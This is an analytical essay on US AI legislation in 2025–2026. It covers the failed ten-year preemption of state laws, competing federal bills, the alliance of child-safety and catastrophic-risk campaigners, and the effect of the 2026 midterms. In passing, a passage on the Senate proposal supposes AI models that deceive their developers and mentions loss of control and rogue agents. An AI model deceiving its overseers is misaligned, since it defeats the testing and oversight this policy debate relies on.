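American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*. Many technology companies would prefer a single federal law that preempts, or overrides, state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from regulating AI, without creating federal safeguards to replace state rules.

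Opponents of the ban talked a great deal about children. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children's use of technology, led 77 organisations against it. Its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 90 percent of 1,022 voters worried about social media's effect on children and teenagers, and that 59 percent opposed the ban. Eighty-one percent agreed that states should not have to "sit on the sidelines for a full decade", but that wording is leading.

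The Senate defeated the ban that July after weeks of debate (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who proposed removing it, argued that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act, a social media bill that she and Blumenthal had sponsored. The unfinished regulation of social media thus directly affected a decision about AI.

Supporters of preemption tried again in December 2025 but failed to attach it to a defence bill (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). President Trump then ordered his advisers to prepare a federal framework. According to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*, the framework was to spare some kinds of state law, including child safety laws but not laws on dangerous models. The plan that the White House published in March 2026 would also shield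 developers from lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV OnPoint* (2026). Anyone who thinks it was a mistake for Section 230 to shield social media companies from lawsuits would have good reason to think the same of this plan.

Three of the bills that followed are based on quite different views of AI. Blackburn's own proposal covers consumer safety, children, platform liability and intellectual property (MultiState, *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026*). It mostly treats AI as an online platform, so of the three it comes closest to regulating AI as another Facebook.

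The Great American AI Act, a draft bill released in June 2026 by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, treats AI more like a hazardous industry. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws aimed at model development (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Auditors would examine OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complains that the draft does too little about advanced AI.

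A third proposal, which Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026, would treat an AI model rather like a new medicine. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the government could stop the release of a model it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in court. Developers would also have a "duty of care", a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The Kids Online Safety Act relies on a duty of care too, so a bill aimed at catastrophe can use a legal tool familiar from efforts to regulate social media.

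The Senate proposal is still not mainly about unfriendly AI. Cruz said it addresses catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which suggests a focus on misuse. Testing whether a model can help someone make a virus does not show whether it would deceive its developers. A power to block releases would also do little about models that companies keep for their own use. The negotiators disagreed about how far the proposal should go (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026) and about who should run the tests. In October Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

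### Crowding out or building a coalition

On one reading of this history, the comparison crowds out rules against loss of control. Before the Senate's August break, Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation to concentrate on child safety. Trump's order offered to spare state laws on children, a concession that could satisfy many voters without restraining the development of dangerous models.

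Transformer's *A deal not worth making* accepts that other issues will probably overshadow the safety of the most advanced models in coming years, but argues that safety campaigners "desperately need" the wider movement against AI. It argues that if they abandoned these allies in return for a deal on preemption, they would have no help in later fights.

The defeat of the ten-year ban is the best evidence for this view. The ban would have stopped states from enforcing laws about both extreme risks and children. New York's RAISE Act makes the largest developers publish safety plans, and its sponsor, Alex Bores, said it would counter companies' incentives to release dangerous models (Transformer, *We're all behind The Curve*). Campaigners who talked mostly about children thus helped keep such a law possible. Voters do not seem to require a choice between the two issues either, since Third Way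 found almost equal support for standards for powerful models and for children's chatbots.

However, it is easier to unite people against a law than behind one. Parents, trade unions and safety researchers could all oppose the ban for their own reasons, but to support a bill they would have to agree on what companies must do. So far the coalition has protected the states' right to make rules but has not won a federal law to prevent loss of control over AI.

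### The midterm elections of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from the Republicans (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). Before the vote, candidates had to take positions on AI, data centres and the political power of technology companies (Hendrix, *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, 2026). The result might seem to support the coalition reading, because it brought to power politicians who want several kinds of stricter rules.

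Observers disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democratic victories. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes them at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim's more cautious judgement is easier to defend, because prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption also hurt the Republicans. National results cannot show which issues moved voters, let alone whether those voters were thinking of Facebook or of rogue agents.

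The clearest votes on AI concerned data centres. Voters in at least 38 places approved bans or restrictions on them, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises an essay by the technology journalist Casey Newton. Neither the comparison with social media nor concern about unfriendly AI explains these votes well, since people can have purely local reasons to object to a data centre. Yet the votes may slow the development of AI more than any safety law has. Hashim quotes a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data centre capacity. Newton points out that companies can build elsewhere.

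The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will better test the two readings. Hashim expects it to pass a bill on the most advanced models within months and thinks Trump might sign it (Revell, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, 2026). If Congress instead passes rules for children's chatbots and then loses interest, the crowding-out reading will look stronger.

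Newton fears that Congress will repeat what it did after 2016, when it debated social media for years without passing meaningful regulation. That left the matter largely to judges and juries, who usually act only after someone has been harmed.
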